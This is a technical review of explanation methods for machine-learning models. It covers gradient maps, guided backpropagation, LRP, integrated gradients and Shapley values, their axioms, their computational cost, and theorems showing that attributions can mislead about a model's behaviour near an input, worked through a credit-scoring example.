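Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that if the slope of f never exceeds G, then the gradient of the blurred function, ∇fσ, changes by at most a constant times G/σ per unit of distance. So fσ has bounded curvature even when f does not, and the Taylor bound applies to it. More noise makes the explanation more stable, but the function being explained is then further from the model. The gap between f and fσ can be as large as Gσ√d, and √d is nearly 400 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Some of the noisy inputs may also be impossible, such as images with pixel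 values outside the valid range, a problem that *AdaptGrad* (2024) tries to reduce.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that SmoothGrad has the same expected value as the slopes of a straight-line model fitted by least squares to f's outputs at the noisy inputs, which requires only queries. The two methods can need very different numbers of samples. On the wiggly function with σ = 0.1, the individual slopes range from about −1000 to 1000, so an average of 50 is typically off from the true value of 0.5 by around 100. A line fitted to 50 outputs is typically off by about 0.001, because the outputs hardly wiggle. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, however, SmoothGrad converged faster.

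### Which output to differentiate

A network that sorts inputs into classes usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits f1, …, fC into probabilities with the softmax function:

pi = exp(fi) / Σj exp(fj).

Researchers often take the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this gradient can change while the model's probabilities stay the same for every input. Adding the same function g(x), which can be any differentiable function, to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change, but each logit's gradient changes by ∇g(x).

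Suppose a lender's network has a logit of x1·x2² for approval, where x1 is the applicant's income, and a constant logit of 0.5 for refusal. The gradient of the approval logit at (1, 1) is (1, 2). Subtracting 10·x1 from both logits leaves every applicant's probability of approval unchanged, but the gradient at the same point becomes (−9, 2). Someone looking at this gradient would think that income counts heavily against the applicant.

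So neither the probabilities nor the decisions determine the logit gradients. Fitting the training labels doesn't determine them either, since the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. The problem is easy to avoid by differentiating something the shift cannot affect. The difference between the approval and refusal logits, for example, has the gradient (1, 2) in both networks, and the shift doesn't change gradients of the probabilities or of the loss either. For tests that delete pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret similarly recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy, not just the change in the logit.

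Logit gradients can be anything, yet they often pick out sensible parts of a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also work as a rough model of what images in each class look like. They tested the idea by training a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra penalty that pushed its logits towards such a model. The gradients became more structured, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the logits the other way made the gradients less structured. If they are right, a sensible-looking logit gradient may show what a typical dog looks like to the network more than how the network distinguishes dogs from cats.

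### Changing the backward pass

Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts from the output and works back one layer at a time. At each ReLU it passes the signal on if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise. In the 2010s several groups changed these rules to get sharper pictures. Guided backpropagation, for instance, also blocks every negative signal at a ReLU.

Guided backpropagation can get the sign of a slope wrong even in a tiny network. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus twice the second. For positive x the output is −x, so the slope is −1. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 and returns +1, and it would still return +1 if the weight were −200. A network with a single hidden unit and an output weight of −1 computes the original function, but for this network guided backpropagation returns 0. The result therefore depends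 on how the function is implemented, so the method lacks the property that Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights. With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. For filters of size 3×3×3, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The filters active on an image patch all have a positive dot product with it, so adding them up with non-negative weights cancels everything except the patch's own direction. The true gradient also has negative weights, so it doesn't recover the image and looks like noise.

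The proof applies only to random weights, not trained ones. But Nie and colleagues found the same behaviour in VGG-16, a trained image classifier, where the guided maps barely changed from one class to another.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different mechanism in methods that pass back only positive contributions, including a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In these methods, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, so it sends every starting vector in nearly the same direction. For example, if each layer's matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the starting vectors (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog" become about (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002) after five layers. The later layers, which decide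 between cat and dog, can therefore affect little more than the map's overall brightness, which researchers normalise away before displaying it.

Their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 fit the theory. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the failure, because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When they removed the mixing, it failed too. One version of LRP also avoids the failure, since on ordinary ReLU networks it equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

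In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain guided backpropagation and LRP with one theory, using weaker assumptions about the random weights than Nie and colleagues needed. They also interpret the maps more favorably, as showing the input information that the network uses. But an untrained network produces much the same map, so the map alone can't show that the network has learned to use anything.

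### Randomisation tests and the replies to them

The best-known evidence against these methods is experimental. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave an intermediate result. The signs were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained because the input is a factor in the map.

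Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. The method still failed when they reran the experiment.

Other researchers questioned the test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that if a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both be right to highlight the digit. They built tasks without this problem, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. On these pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed the test. This is consistent with the theory, because guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, and training changes those too.

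Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise scores almost perfectly on these checks, because the noise after randomisation never resembles the noise before it. Gradients may score well partly because they are noisy. Randomising only the top layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should stay blank there. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than plain gradients.

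Researchers now tend to use the test more modestly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among others and reports that the SplitLRP method barely responds to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the random network as a null hypothesis, so a finding about a trained network should be stronger than the result of the same analysis on a random one.

Given these replies, passing the test provides almost no evidence, and failing it is harder to interpret. The replies do much less to weaken the finding that some maps stay the same when the class changes, because that comparison keeps every weight fixed and changes only which output of the network is explained. For one photograph, Sixt and colleagues obtained almost identical LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", so a user can't learn from either map why the network chose one class over the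 other.

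## Integrated gradients and Shapley values: what their axioms settle

Because a gradient describes only very small changes, it can miss a feature that made a large difference to the output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the input x. Shapley values, which come from game theory, also measure changes from a baseline, but they switch each feature to its value in x in a single step. Researchers often justify both methods by citing theorems that no other method satisfies certain reasonable axioms.

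### Integrated gradients

The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGi = (xi − xi′)·∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. Take the credit score x1·x2² at (1, 1), with a blank form, (0, 0), as the baseline:

1. The line consists of the points (t, t).
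2. At each point the slope for income is x2² = t², and the slope for the repayment record is 2·x1·x2 = 2t².
3. The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so income gets 1/3 and the repayment record gets 2/3.

The attributions sum to 1, the amount the score rises between the two forms. For any differentiable f, the attributions sum to the change in output. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum of each slope times xi − xi′, and integrating that rate gives f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

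Recording income on a scale of 0 to 10 changes its plain gradient but not its integrated-gradients attribution, because the factor xi − xi′ cancels the units. But the same factor means that a feature's attribution is zero whenever the feature has its baseline value. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions a network that identifies a blackbird. If the baseline is a black image, the bird's black pixels receive zero attribution.

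### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method divides a payoff among players who can cooperate in groups. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players. The value function v(S) specifies what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are known, and the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ]·[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The weight is the share of all d! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, reveal the features in a random order, note how much the output changes when i appears, and average over the orders.

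With the blank form as the baseline, an unknown feature counts as 0. The credit score stays at 0 until both features are known, so the feature revealed last gets the full increase of 1. Each feature comes last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2 on average.

The baseline can also be a distribution. Suppose other applicants are spread uniformly over the unit square, and v(S) is the score averaged over their values of the unknown features. The averages of x1 and x2² are 1/2 and 1/3, so v is 1/6 with nothing known, 1/3 with only income known, 1/2 with only the repayment record known, and 1 with both. If income comes first, it adds 1/6 and the repayment record then adds 2/3. In the other order, the repayment record adds 1/3 and income adds 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives income (1/6 + 1/2)/2 = 1/3 and the repayment record (2/3 + 1/3)/2 = 1/2.

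Integrated gradients can use the same distribution by averaging the results over many baselines.

| Method | Baseline | Income | Repayment record | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Uniform | 11/36 | 19/36 | 5/6 |
| Shapley values | Uniform | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Every row adds up to the applicant's score minus the baseline score, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

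With a single baseline, both methods add up a function's slopes along paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients use the diagonal, and Shapley values average the two paths along the edges of the square. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if we divide each feature's change into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player, the Shapley values of a smooth function approach its integrated gradients.

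The two methods can still give the same feature very different credit. Suppose a score is the smaller of x1 and x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the applicant is at (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, because it is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

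### The axioms and Shapley's theorem

The main axioms are:

- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to f(x) minus the baseline output. For Shapley values, the usual name is efficiency.
- *Dummy.* A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Symmetry.* If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in x and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
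- *Additivity.* The attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each model.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks with the same decision function get the same attributions.

Completeness, dummy and additivity together imply a property called linearity: if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution is that of its own function. Additivity lets us explain the functions separately, and the dummy axiom gives each feature zero for all the functions that don't use it. (Many papers use the word "linearity" for additivity itself, extended to multiples of a model.)

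Shapley's theorem states that, for a fixed value function, Shapley values are the only division that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and additivity. The uniform baseline shows why. Knowing income alone adds 1/6 to the average score, knowing the repayment record alone adds 1/3, and knowing both adds a further 1/3 on top of those amounts. Each amount can be treated as a separate game that yields it only once certain features are known. Features outside the game get nothing, by the dummy axiom. The features inside it are interchangeable, so they split the amount equally, by symmetry and completeness. Additivity then combines the games, which gives income 1/6 + 1/6 and the repayment record 1/3 + 1/6. Every value function can be broken into games like these, so the axioms always determine a single division.

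Without additivity, the other Shapley axioms don't determine a unique attribution. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that satisfies the other axioms by giving dummy features zero and splitting the total equally among the rest. For a score of 0.9·income + 0.1·savings, this rule would give the two features equal credit at (1, 1), which seems absurd. Adding additivity gives the sensible answer, 0.9 for income and 0.1 for savings.

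It is much less clear that additivity is appropriate for models that aren't sums. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features that each average zero. Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the output, even if one of them has a far larger value than the others.

### The uniqueness claim for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that integrated gradients is unique. They claimed that completeness, dummy, additivity (extended to multiples) and implementation invariance allow only path methods, which add up slopes along some path from x′ to x. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry.

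Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim about path methods is false. The claim relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions don't hold for models, and without them, methods using paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

For example, a path can start from the blank form, raise income to 1, raise the repayment record to 1, lower income to 0, lower the repayment record to 0, and then raise income and the repayment record again, in that order. Adding up the changes in the credit score as each feature moves gives income −1 and the repayment record 2. A method that uses paths like this one satisfies all four axioms, but it gives income a negative attribution even though more income never lowers the score. The cost-sharing theorem allows only paths on which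 no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths, none of which could give a negative attribution here.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding another axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards x. For continuously differentiable models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, dummy and additivity are exactly those that average attributions over paths along which no feature reverses direction. To prove this, they add to f a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, apply the cost-sharing theorem to the sum, and subtract the linear part.

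The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along kinks. (Integrated gradients don't even exist for max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole line is a kink.)

Single-baseline Shapley values are also an average of such paths, so the repaired theorem allows both methods. Symmetry doesn't force a method to use the straight line either, because it restricts the path only when two features share the same baseline value and the same final value. A method could take the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, rule this out by also requiring that a change in a feature's units or zero point leaves the attributions unchanged. With that requirement, integrated gradients is the only method that respects symmetry and uses a single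 path along which no feature reverses direction.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterize integrated gradients by how it divides a product of powers among the features. With a baseline of zero, each feature gets a share proportional to its exponent, so x1 gets 1/3 of x1·x2² and x2 gets 2/3. Shapley values split any such product equally, which they consider naive for a function like x1¹⁰⁰·x2.

But the exponents depend on how the lender records the data. If the lender stores the square of the repayment record, z = x2², the same score becomes x1·z, and integrated gradients give each feature 1/2. The axiom about units covers a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, but not squares or logarithms. Single-baseline Shapley values stay the same however the lender records each feature, because they depend only on the outputs for mixtures of the applicant's form and the baseline form.

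Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best. They suggest that the less common axioms indicate when integrated gradients are preferable.

### Uniqueness is not usefulness

Even when everyone agrees on an attribution, it may not answer the user's question. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person at x = 1, whose output is 2, gets an attribution of 2. Completeness alone determines this number. The person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but any change in x would lower it.

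With one feature, the attribution measures how far the output is from the average. With several features, it measures something more complicated, either an average over feature orderings (Shapley values) or a sum of gradients along a line (integrated gradients). The axioms guarantee that these attributions are consistent in certain ways, but nobody has derived the axioms from what a loan applicant wants to know. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction, in a precise logical sense, gets more credit than a relevant one.

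Completeness can also conflict with properties people expect of attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks. They call an attribution weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout each linear region. Gradients have this property, but a method that satisfies completeness can't in general, because its attributions must sum to f(x) − f(x′), and f(x) usually changes within a region.

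The theorem of Srinivas and Fleuret uses a broader notion of completeness, which only requires that someone who has the attributions and the input can recover the output. The underlying problem is that a linear function of d features has d slopes and a constant term, while an attribution has only d numbers. (Strictly speaking, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read the result.)

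Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a score that equals x1 + 3·x2 while both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 once both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute 2.5 to x1 and 3.5 to x2 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). Both points are in the region where a small change in x1 matters three times as much as one in x2, so they find the first result counterintuitive. But it correctly describes the whole line from the baseline, since two-thirds of the line to (1.5, 1.5) is in the region where x2 matters more.

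Their own method, full-gradients, has both properties because it also gives credit to the network's constant terms, called biases. The total credit for the biases depends only on f, but how it is divided among them depends on how the network implements f. A method that gives only d numbers has to give up one of the two properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how badly such methods can mislead people about the model's behaviour near x when they are complete and linear.

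### What does the model output when a feature is unknown?

Shapley's theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the value function. An ordinary model needs a complete form, so there are several ways to define its output for an incomplete one:

- *Single baseline:* v(S) = f(xS, x′rest). Unknown features take their baseline values.
- *Interventional:* v(S) = E[ f(xS, Xrest) ]. Unknown features take the values of a random applicant.
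- *Conditional:* v(S) = E[ f(X) | XS = xS ]. The average covers only applicants who match x on the known features.

The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, as in the uniform example. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a tiny model to show how they can differ when features are dependent. In lending terms, let x1 be 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and let x2 be 1 for a wealthy district and 0 for a poor one. Half the applicants are at (1, 1) and half are at (0, 0). The paper's model returns x1 and ignores x2. The table adds two more models and gives the attributions for an applicant at (1, 1).

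| Model | Interventional: income, district | Conditional: income, district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x1·x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Conditional averaging gives the district half the credit even though the model f doesn't use it. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, whose axioms apply to the value function v. Although the district is a dummy feature for f, it isn't one for v, because learning the district changes the conditional average.

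For any real applicant, all three models give the same score. Conditional averaging uses only real applicants, so it can't distinguish the models. Interventional averaging can, but only by using the models' scores for applicants who don't exist, those with a high income in a poor district or a low income in a wealthy one.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. They treat the numbers entered into the model as the causes of its output and ask what happens when someone sets some of them by hand. Setting one number doesn't affect the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. This argument requires no knowledge of how income affects where people live, so the resulting values don't predict what would happen if an applicant earned more and then moved house. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that includes such causal relations.

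The opposing view is that unrealistic inputs are a poor guide to a model. Lenders often use features that depend on each other, such as income, debts and the ratio between them. Mixing two applicants' forms produces a ratio that doesn't match the other two numbers, a combination the model never saw in training. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, says the output at such inputs has little practical relevance. Kumar and colleagues say a dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves well on the mixed forms.

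One problem with conditional values is that they depend on which columns the lender lists. In the uniform example, suppose the lender adds an exact copy of the repayment record, which leaves every real applicant's score unchanged. By a formula that Kumar and colleagues derive, income's attribution rises from 1/3 to 7/18, while the repayment record and its copy get 2/9 each. Their total is 4/9, less than the 1/2 that the record had on its own.

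The conditional distributions are also hard to estimate, because there may be a different one for every set of known features and the data rarely determine them. Sundararajan and Najmi consider averaging over the training cases that match the known features. If nobody else has exactly the applicant's income, or the same value of any other feature, then revealing any one feature leaves the applicant as the only match. The first feature revealed gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same attribution after averaging over the orders.

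They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features. Conditional averaging gave the ignored features credit, and a tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten attributions identical. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches helped, but the results depended on how similar the patients had to be. Newer methods, such as the one in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), estimate the conditional distributions with a separate model, whose errors carry over into the explanation.

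The choice between interventional and conditional values, which Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22, is easier once the question is specific. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reads a person's district should use interventional values, since conditional ones can credit district even when the model ignores it. If the worry is that a lender uses district as a stand-in for ethnicity, which isn't on the form, the auditor may want conditional values because they can credit ethnicity even though the model never reads it. Either way, the attributions are hard to interpret without the value function, so an explanation card would have to include it.

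### Additive models

For one important class of models, interventional Shapley values have a simple meaning. Suppose that f is additive:

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + … + gd(xd).

Revealing feature i replaces the average of gi with gi(xi) and changes nothing else, whichever features are already known. So φi = gi(xi) − E[gi(Xi)] in every order, however strongly the features depend on each other. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove this as part of a more general theorem in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. Their result for conditional values requires the features to be independent. Without independence, conditional averaging can misattribute credit even when the model is additive, as it does with half the credit for the model x1 in the table.

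Plotting a feature's attributions for many applicants therefore traces out gi, up to a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on US census data and computed attributions with KernelSHAP, a popular program that approximates interventional values. The points lay almost exactly on the model's curve, which had sharp steps. The guarantee covers each explained applicant, but not the curve between those points if it can jump freely.

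For other models, Bordt and von Luxburg show that every value function of the kinds above splits f into a part for each feature, a part for each pair, and so on. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = fi + (1/2)·(all pair terms with i) + (1/3)·(all triple terms with i) + …

With the uniform baseline, the credit score has the parts (x1 − 1/2)/3 for income, (x2² − 1/3)/2 for the repayment record, and (x1 − 1/2)(x2² − 1/3) for the pair. At (1, 1) these equal 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, the same amounts as in the proof of Shapley's theorem.

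Shapley values don't show how much of an attribution comes from interactions. The linear score (2/3)·x1 + x2 − 2/3 has no interactions, but at (1, 1) it has the same output as the credit score, the same average and the same Shapley values, 1/3 and 1/2. If the applicant's repayment record fell by half, the linear score would be 0.5, just enough for approval, while the credit score would be 0.25. A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero because its interactions have opposite signs and cancel.

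The reader of the attributions therefore needs to know from some other source that the model is additive, unless the explanation reports interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features, and prove that these recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features. But 30 features already form 435 pairs, and larger interactions are difficult to estimate. In their test with a checkerboard pattern, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way one would have needed too many samples to be practical.

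### The cost of exact Shapley values

The formula for φi has a term for every subset of the other features. With 30 features, that is more than 500 million terms for each attribution, and each term may contain an average over a whole population. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the features are independent and each has finitely many possible values, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time exactly when computing the model's average output does.

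It is easy to get the average from the Shapley values, since by completeness it equals f(x) minus their sum. The other direction is more surprising. For yes/no features, the method for finding φi is as follows:

1. Choose a number z > 0. Set each of the other features to the applicant's value with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution.
2. The features are still independent, so the routine for averages can compute the model's average output for this new population.
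3. That average is a weighted sum of v(S) over all subsets S of the other features, and the weights depend only on z and the size of S.
4. Repeat this for d different values of z, and solve the resulting linear equations for the total of v(S) over all subsets of each size.
5. Carry out steps 1 to 4 once with feature i fixed at "yes" and once with it fixed at "no". The weights in the Shapley formula also depend only on size, so these totals are enough to calculate φi.

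Exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees if the features are independent. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that they can also be computed efficiently for a class of logical circuits, and that for some other models even approximating them is hard.

Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For logistic regression, this hardness applies to the predicted probability. The model computes that probability from the log-odds, which are a linear function of the features, so the Shapley values of the log-odds take one multiplication each.

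When features depend on each other, conditional values are much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing them can be #P-hard even for trivial classifiers under a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent once a single hidden category is known. Computing them from a finite dataset is also #P-hard. So a well-known fast algorithm for decision trees, which was incorrect as published, can't be repaired to compute exact conditional values from a dataset in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. Interventional values for trees avoid this difficulty because a program can compute values with each case in the dataset as the single baseline, then average them.

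Sampling random orders is the usual alternative to exact computation. If scores lie between 0 and 1, revealing a feature changes the score by at most 1 in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then guarantees that about 74,000 random orders, each with a randomly drawn baseline, estimate an interventional value to within 0.01 with 95% probability. The required number of orders doesn't depend on the number of features.

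The sampling guarantee limits absolute error, so it is compatible with the proof that approximation can be hard, which concerns error relative to the size of the value. The difference matters when there are many features. For example, if the attributions of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 image are all positive and sum to 1, their average is 0.0001, a hundredth of the permitted error.

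## Why attributions that sum to the output can fail to show nearby behaviour

A refused applicant who sees a large positive attribution for income will probably conclude that more income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues ask when conclusions like this are justified. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and the single-baseline and interventional versions of Shapley values. (Linearity here requires the dummy axiom as well as additivity. Conditional Shapley values are additive but can violate the dummy axiom when features depend on each other, so the theorem need not apply to them.)

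### Drawing a conclusion as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. The reader wants to decide between two hypotheses about f near x, such as H0, "a slightly higher income would not raise the score", and H1, "it would". The reader has the attributions φ(f, x) but cannot query f. A test h is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting H0, so it can also take account of the baseline and the applicant's position. Two numbers measure how good it is:

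specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(φ(f, x)) over all models f for which H0 is true,

sensitivity = the smallest value of h(φ(f, x)) over all models f for which H1 is true.

These are the guaranteed chances of being right under H0 and under H1. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects H0 with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better than this total of 1, given two assumptions:

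- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of x that the hypotheses are about.
- The model class is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions that behave one way inside the neighbourhood and another way outside it.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This is a misreading, because integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from methods that do. (A different result with a similar name, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), does concern incompatible requirements, for rankings of correlated features.)

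### The proof with one feature

If a model has one feature, completeness alone determines its attribution:

φ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline.

So the attribution depends only on the score at x and the average score. Suppose a lender scores people by the number of credit accounts they hold, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other applicants are spread uniformly over the scale, and the applicant is at 0.75. Here are three possible models, each made of straight lines:

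| Model | Score as accounts go from 0 to 1 | Close to 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | Rising |
| B | Stays at 0 until 0.25, rises to 1 at 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at 1 | Falling |
| C | Rises from 0 to 0.75 at 2/3, then stays at 0.75 | Flat |

All three models give the applicant a score of 0.75 and have an average score of 0.5, so each attribution is 0.25. Using a blank form as the baseline doesn't distinguish them either, since all three score it 0 and each attribution becomes 0.75.

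Any test of whether more accounts would raise the score receives the same number for A and B, so it rejects H0 with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − p because H0 is true of B, and its sensitivity is at most p because H1 is true of A.

The same construction works for other positions, baselines and hypotheses:

1. Choose two behaviours inside the neighbourhood, one that fits H0 and one that fits H1, with the same output at x.
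2. Extend both functions beyond the neighbourhood in any way, and compare their average outputs over the baseline.
3. If the averages differ, add a bump to one of the functions somewhere outside the neighbourhood where the baseline has some probability, and adjust its height until the averages match.

The first assumption guarantees a place to put the bump, and the second guarantees that the resulting function is still in the class. The class doesn't have to be very rich. Model B, for example, is a network with two ReLU units, 4·max(0, x − 0.25) − 5·max(0, x − 0.5).

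### More features

Even with ten attributions, one for each of ten features, the reader cannot work out the model's nearby behaviour. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, then by linearity the argument above applies to each feature separately.

For example, suppose a score is the sum of ten functions, one per feature, each of which could be A or B, and the applicant is at 0.75 on every feature. All 1,024 possible models, one for each combination of rising and falling functions, give the applicant the same score and the same ten attributions. These models are additive, the class for which Shapley values have their simplest meaning.

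The theorem is about the attributions for a single input. Someone who also had the attributions at 0.7 and 0.8 could tell A from B, because A's attribution rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while B's falls from 0.3 to 0.2. But the scores alone at those two inputs would tell them apart just as well.

### Recourse and spurious features

Recourse is a change an applicant could make to get a better decision. If the lender approves at 0.8, the applicant needs slightly more accounts under model A and slightly fewer under model B, while no number of accounts is enough under model C. An attribution of 0.25 is compatible with all three models.

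Attributions are also used to find spurious features, which the model relies on but shouldn't, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Here H0 is that the output doesn't depend on the feature near x. Models A and C have the same attribution, so no test based on it can reliably distinguish a feature that matters locally from one that doesn't.

A feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) lists as a property of attribution scores that such a feature can change arbitrarily without affecting the prediction, but this is false for Shapley values in general. Under model A, an applicant at 0.5 has exactly the average score, so the number of accounts gets an attribution of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

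According to Cheon and colleagues, US companies typically meet their duty to explain credit refusals by computing SHAP or LIME scores and listing the top features in a letter. In one of their examples, a model trained on a public credit dataset refuses a loan, and SHAP highlights four features. Some of these, such as age, are fixed, and no feasible change to any of the others would reverse the decision. Changing either of two features that SHAP did not highlight, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have reversed it.

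### How often do attributions mislead?

The theorem shows that a test can fail for some models in the class, but not how often. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average-case result. For a simple class of polynomials, the attribution often has the wrong sign. Their proof assumes the baseline has mean zero.

A small calculation shows how common such errors can be. Let f(x) = ax + bx², where a and b are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and the same variance, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, the attribution is a/2 − b/12 and the slope is a + b. Their signs differ about 30% of the time. The signs differ about 17% of the time at x = 1, and the rate approaches 50% as x approaches zero. So the attribution carries some information about direction in most of this range, but not enough for an applicant to rely on it.

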